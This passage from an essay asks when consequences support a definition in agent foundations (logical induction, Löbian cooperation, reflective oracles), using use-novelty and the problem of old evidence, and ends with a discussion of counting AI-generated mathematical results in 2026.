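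The strictest answer is that only empirical success counts. Even a surprising theorem only adds to what we know about the definition it follows from. A criterion for good reasoning could imply many attractive theorems and still be unrelated to how any successful reasoner works. Only observations of people, animals or machines could show a connection.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different achievements. An existence proof shows that the desiderata on a list are compatible, but it supports every definition that meets them equally. Properties that nobody built into a definition support that definition in particular. Observations support the further claim that the definition describes real reasoners, but if all progress required them, Turing's answer to Hilbert would not count as progress. The sceptic is right about properties that an author built in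 one at a time.

### Use-novelty for theorems

For mathematics, the rule could be that a property supports a definition if nobody adjusted the definition to secure it. The property would count even if people already wanted it, just as Mercury's orbit supports general relativity even though astronomers already knew about the orbit.

Some cases are easy to judge. PrudentBot's cooperation with itself doesn't count as novel, because its designers gave it the extra axiom for that purpose. But FairBot also cooperates with Oesterheld's simulating program, which he published five years after FairBot, and that result counts as novel because nobody adjusted FairBot to produce it.

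For logical induction, the answer depends on how Garrabrant found the criterion. If he had started from the idea that nobody should be able to exploit a reasoner, all ten further properties would be use-novel. But in 2015, before he found the criterion, he had an algorithm that passed the Benford test, though its probability for any one sentence didn't obviously converge. Demski had another whose probabilities became coherent in the limit. Garrabrant spent about ten months looking for one algorithm that did both.

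One day in February 2016, he noticed that both properties follow if no gambler can exploit the reasoner. Jessica Taylor, a coauthor of the paper, suggested that the bets should change continuously with the probabilities, as in the work on reflective oracles. That day the two proved that such a reasoner exists and has both properties.

Garrabrant adopted the criterion because it implied coherence in the limit and the learning of statistical patterns, so neither property supports it. Approximate coherence before the limit is doubtful support, because he had pursued a version of it as a subgoal. The other seven properties, including calibration, self-knowledge and self-trust, do support the criterion. The first algorithm with both of the properties he was looking for also had nearly all the others.

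Non-dogmatism, one of the seven desiderata, requires that a reasoner not approach certainty that a sentence is false unless the sentence has a disproof. If the price of a sentence without a disproof fell towards 0, a trader could buy one ticket on it for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on. The trader could eventually hold any number of tickets for a total of at most 1, and nobody could prove that they wouldn't all pay out. Such possible winnings count as profit under the criterion, so it rules out this fall in price without a separate clause requiring non-dogmatism.

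This example suggests that we can apply the rule without knowing the history, by following Worrall's advice and inspecting the derivation for tailored assumptions. A rival criterion could meet the same desiderata by naming one trader for each and requiring only that none of those traders can profit. The actual criterion covers every efficient trader. Its limits on running time and on sudden changes in orders are there so that a program can compute suitable prices. By this standard, even the two properties Garrabrant was looking for seem to follow without tailored assumptions.

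Inspection is the better guide when the definition is short, but it can miss some kinds of tailoring. Someone might try fifty elegant general ideas and publish the only one that worked, and a reader would find nothing suspicious in the derivation. The list of desiderata could be biased too, since Garrabrant and colleagues compiled it for a paper about a criterion they had already found. In their favour, they included five desiderata that their algorithm fails or doesn't clearly meet. For example, it fails the efficiency requirement because it is too slow for anyone to use.

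### Can a theorem be a risky prediction?

Lakatos admired predictions that could have failed. One might object that a theorem could never have failed, because the definition entailed it all along.

But Einstein's equations also entailed the right motion for Mercury before he knew that they did, and his calculation might have given the wrong one. Someone who writes a definition takes the same risk. Critch, Dennis and Russell were wrong about how their program would treat CooperateBot, even though the program's definition already determined the answer.

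The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem in 1980, now known as the problem of old evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory T given evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E).

If evidence E is already certain, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1 for a theory T, so P(T | E) = P(T). Astronomers were practically certain of Mercury's orbit by 1915, so by this reasoning the orbit couldn't have made general relativity more probable. Almost everyone thinks it did. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that people learned that the theory *implies* the orbit. A physicist who hadn't done the calculation could be unsure of that and become more confident in the theory on finding out.

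The same idea works for definitions. Suppose a reader gives a new criterion a 20% chance of capturing good reasoning. She thinks that a criterion that captures it would imply self-trust with probability 0.9, and that one that doesn't would imply it with probability 0.3. When she reads a proof that the criterion implies self-trust, her confidence should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

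If she knew the author had adjusted the criterion until it implied self-trust, both probabilities would be 1 and her confidence would stay at 20%. The calculation therefore supports the use-novelty rule. It also shows that a property is weak evidence for a definition if bad definitions are almost as likely to have it as good ones.

Strictly speaking, the laws of probability don't permit this reader's uncertainty, because they require her to give every mathematical truth probability 1 from the start, including the truth that this criterion implies self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to replace this requirement with one that a limited reasoner could meet, and they put the use of old evidence on their list. But they call their success on that item "interesting but unclear", and they credit Ellery Eells with finding flaws in Garber's arguments. The objection still fails, because people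 plainly do learn from proofs, though it is less clear how much they should learn from one.

### What people found after 2016

A better test of a definition is what people derive from it after its author has stopped changing it. For logical induction, those later results concern how beliefs change, how to interpret selective evidence, and how inductors behave in games.

In a June 2020 talk, which Demski and Pace published as a transcript, Demski concluded from logical induction that Bayes' rule is only one way a rational agent can change its beliefs. The usual Bayesian reasoner changes its beliefs only when it observes something for certain, and then follows Bayes' rule. A logical inductor also changes its beliefs by thinking for longer. Each day it looks for prices at which many traders' orders balance, and the resulting beliefs need not match what Bayes' rule would give for any particular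 observation.

The difference matters when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is right. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and considers these equally likely. The coin then lands heads once, tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. The odds are 2 to 1 for heads after the first toss, 16 to 1 for tails after the sixth, and about 2 million to 1 for heads after the thirty-first. The swings keep growing forever. If a logical inductor's price for a sentence kept swinging like this, a trader could buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.9 again and again, so the price has to settle.

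This idea was only partly unforeseen. Garrabrant and colleagues knew that a limited reasoner couldn't be perfectly Bayesian, and asked only for an approximation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had defended the broader view, which he called "radical probabilism", much earlier. Demski acknowledges, in Demski and Pace, that Jeffrey reached it without thinking about mathematical uncertainty at all. Huttegger, a philosopher in Jeffrey's tradition, similarly treats Bayes' rule as the only consistent way to update in one special but important class of learning situations. So the idea wasn't new, but two quite different starting points led to it. This is some evidence of agreement, the test that logical induction had not yet passed. However, nobody has shown that Jeffrey's conditions and the criterion are equivalent.

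Demski also worked on filtered evidence, which is what a listener gets from a speaker who tells the truth but chooses what to mention. A juror, for example, should consider why a lawyer mentioned one fact and not another. Demski argued that a computable listener with coherent beliefs can't do this in full generality. Roughly, suppose the listener is certain that the speaker is truthful, but thinks the speaker might assert any sentence that isn't refutable. The listener then gives each refutable sentence probability 0 of being asserted and every other sentence a positive probability. By computing these probabilities ever more precisely, a program could list all the sentences that aren't refutable. Another program could list the refutable ones by searching for disproofs. Together, the two programs would decide which sentences are refutable, which no program can do.

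Filtered evidence wasn't among the seventeen desiderata, so the result about it looks unforeseen. But the result is stronger evidence against the older ideal of coherent belief than for the logical induction criterion. A logical inductor escapes the argument because its beliefs needn't be coherent on any given day, but that doesn't mean it would handle filtered evidence well.

The result about games concerns *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate their moves through a shared signal. For example, two drivers on a narrow road could both watch a coin toss and keep left on heads and right on tails. Neither would gain by ignoring the coin while the other followed it. Alex Appel argued that logical inductors of similar strength approach a correlated equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly. They need no common oracle, but a correlated equilibrium is weaker than a Nash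 equilibrium.

Nobody adjusted the criterion to get this result, so the result passes the use-novelty test, but it was foreseeable. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had proved in 1997 that players who make calibrated predictions and play best responses to them approach correlated equilibria. Calibration was on the list of desiderata, and Appel's argument adapts their proof. Foster and Vohra deserve most of the credit for the surprise.

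### The cases compared

The table applies the same questions to all five cases. An "outside problem" is one the researchers weren't trying to solve when they chose the definition.

| Case | Desideratum met | Unplanned consequence | Outside problem solved | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle (endless chains) | An agent can approve an unlimited series of successors | None of note | None known | Trust in claims that something will eventually happen |
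| Probabilistic self-reference | Beliefs about one's own probabilities are accurate within any margin | The reasoner gives probability 0 to its own coherence and reflectiveness | None known | Exact self-knowledge, and any program that computes the beliefs |
| Reflective oracles | Agents can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world | The class of strategies violates Nachbar's purity condition | The grain of truth problem | Players who don't share an oracle |
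| Logical induction | A program can compute the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them | Calibration, non-dogmatism and self-trust; correlated equilibria | None clearly | Certainty about true but unprovable general laws, and guarantees for a particular day |
| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Programs with different code cooperate without being open to exploitation | FairBot cooperates with Oesterheld's simulating program | None known | Opponents whose code is hidden or too complex to prove things about |

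Unplanned consequences can count against a definition as well as for it. Nobody working on probabilistic self-reference wanted a reasoner that is certain that it is something other than what it is. This consequence counts against the definition about as strongly as self-trust counts in favor of logical induction.

Reflective oracles have the best entry under outside problems, and logical induction has the most unplanned properties. Proving twice as many theorems along the way would not have improved either row.

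### Why a count of theorems can't measure progress

It has recently become much harder to defend one count of new theorems over another. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families, and a family can include consequences of its main result or other proofs of it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, gives a total of 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems come with a proof that a machine can check. Someone counting OpenAI's new results could defend any of these four numbers.

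There is a bigger problem than the choice of unit. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, dates from August. Going from ten advances to 372 families in about two months is a 37-fold increase, but it would be absurd to conclude that people's understanding of mathematics grew at that rate.

Counting theorems never made sense in principle as a way to measure progress, because a short program can print 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on forever, and every line is a theorem. The number of published theorems was a tolerable sign of progress only because proofs took people so much effort that they rarely bothered with pointless ones. By contrast, OpenAI's model needed about three hours of computing for an average result.

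In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass-producing solutions could undermine that understanding. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), similarly says that people who struggle with a problem find new tools and questions on the way, while AI models "just skip to the end". Lakatos's history of uniform convergence fits this worry, since on his account Seidel found the concept by working out where Cauchy's proof failed.

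In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that standards of understanding have always changed. Some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and he expects communities of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce. These communities may well succeed, since a machine's proof can contain ideas as good as Seidel's. But the progress would then lie in those ideas, and people would have to find them in the proof before judging them.

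Formal verification doesn't remove this work. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version checked in Lean. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who studied the paper to understand the verified proof would be studying the wrong argument.

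If theorems became easy to produce, the sceptic's complaint would be much stronger in agent foundations. A capable system with a list of desiderata could search thousands of definitions and return one that meets them all. This would still show that the desiderata are compatible. But people would need to know what the system had tried and rejected to judge whether the definition deserves any further credit, and OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

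One precaution would be to withhold some desiderata and check afterwards whether the definition meets them. They would serve as Worrall's independent data, which had no role in fixing the theory. Somebody would have to write new desiderata for this, since the published lists would probably be in an AI system's training data.
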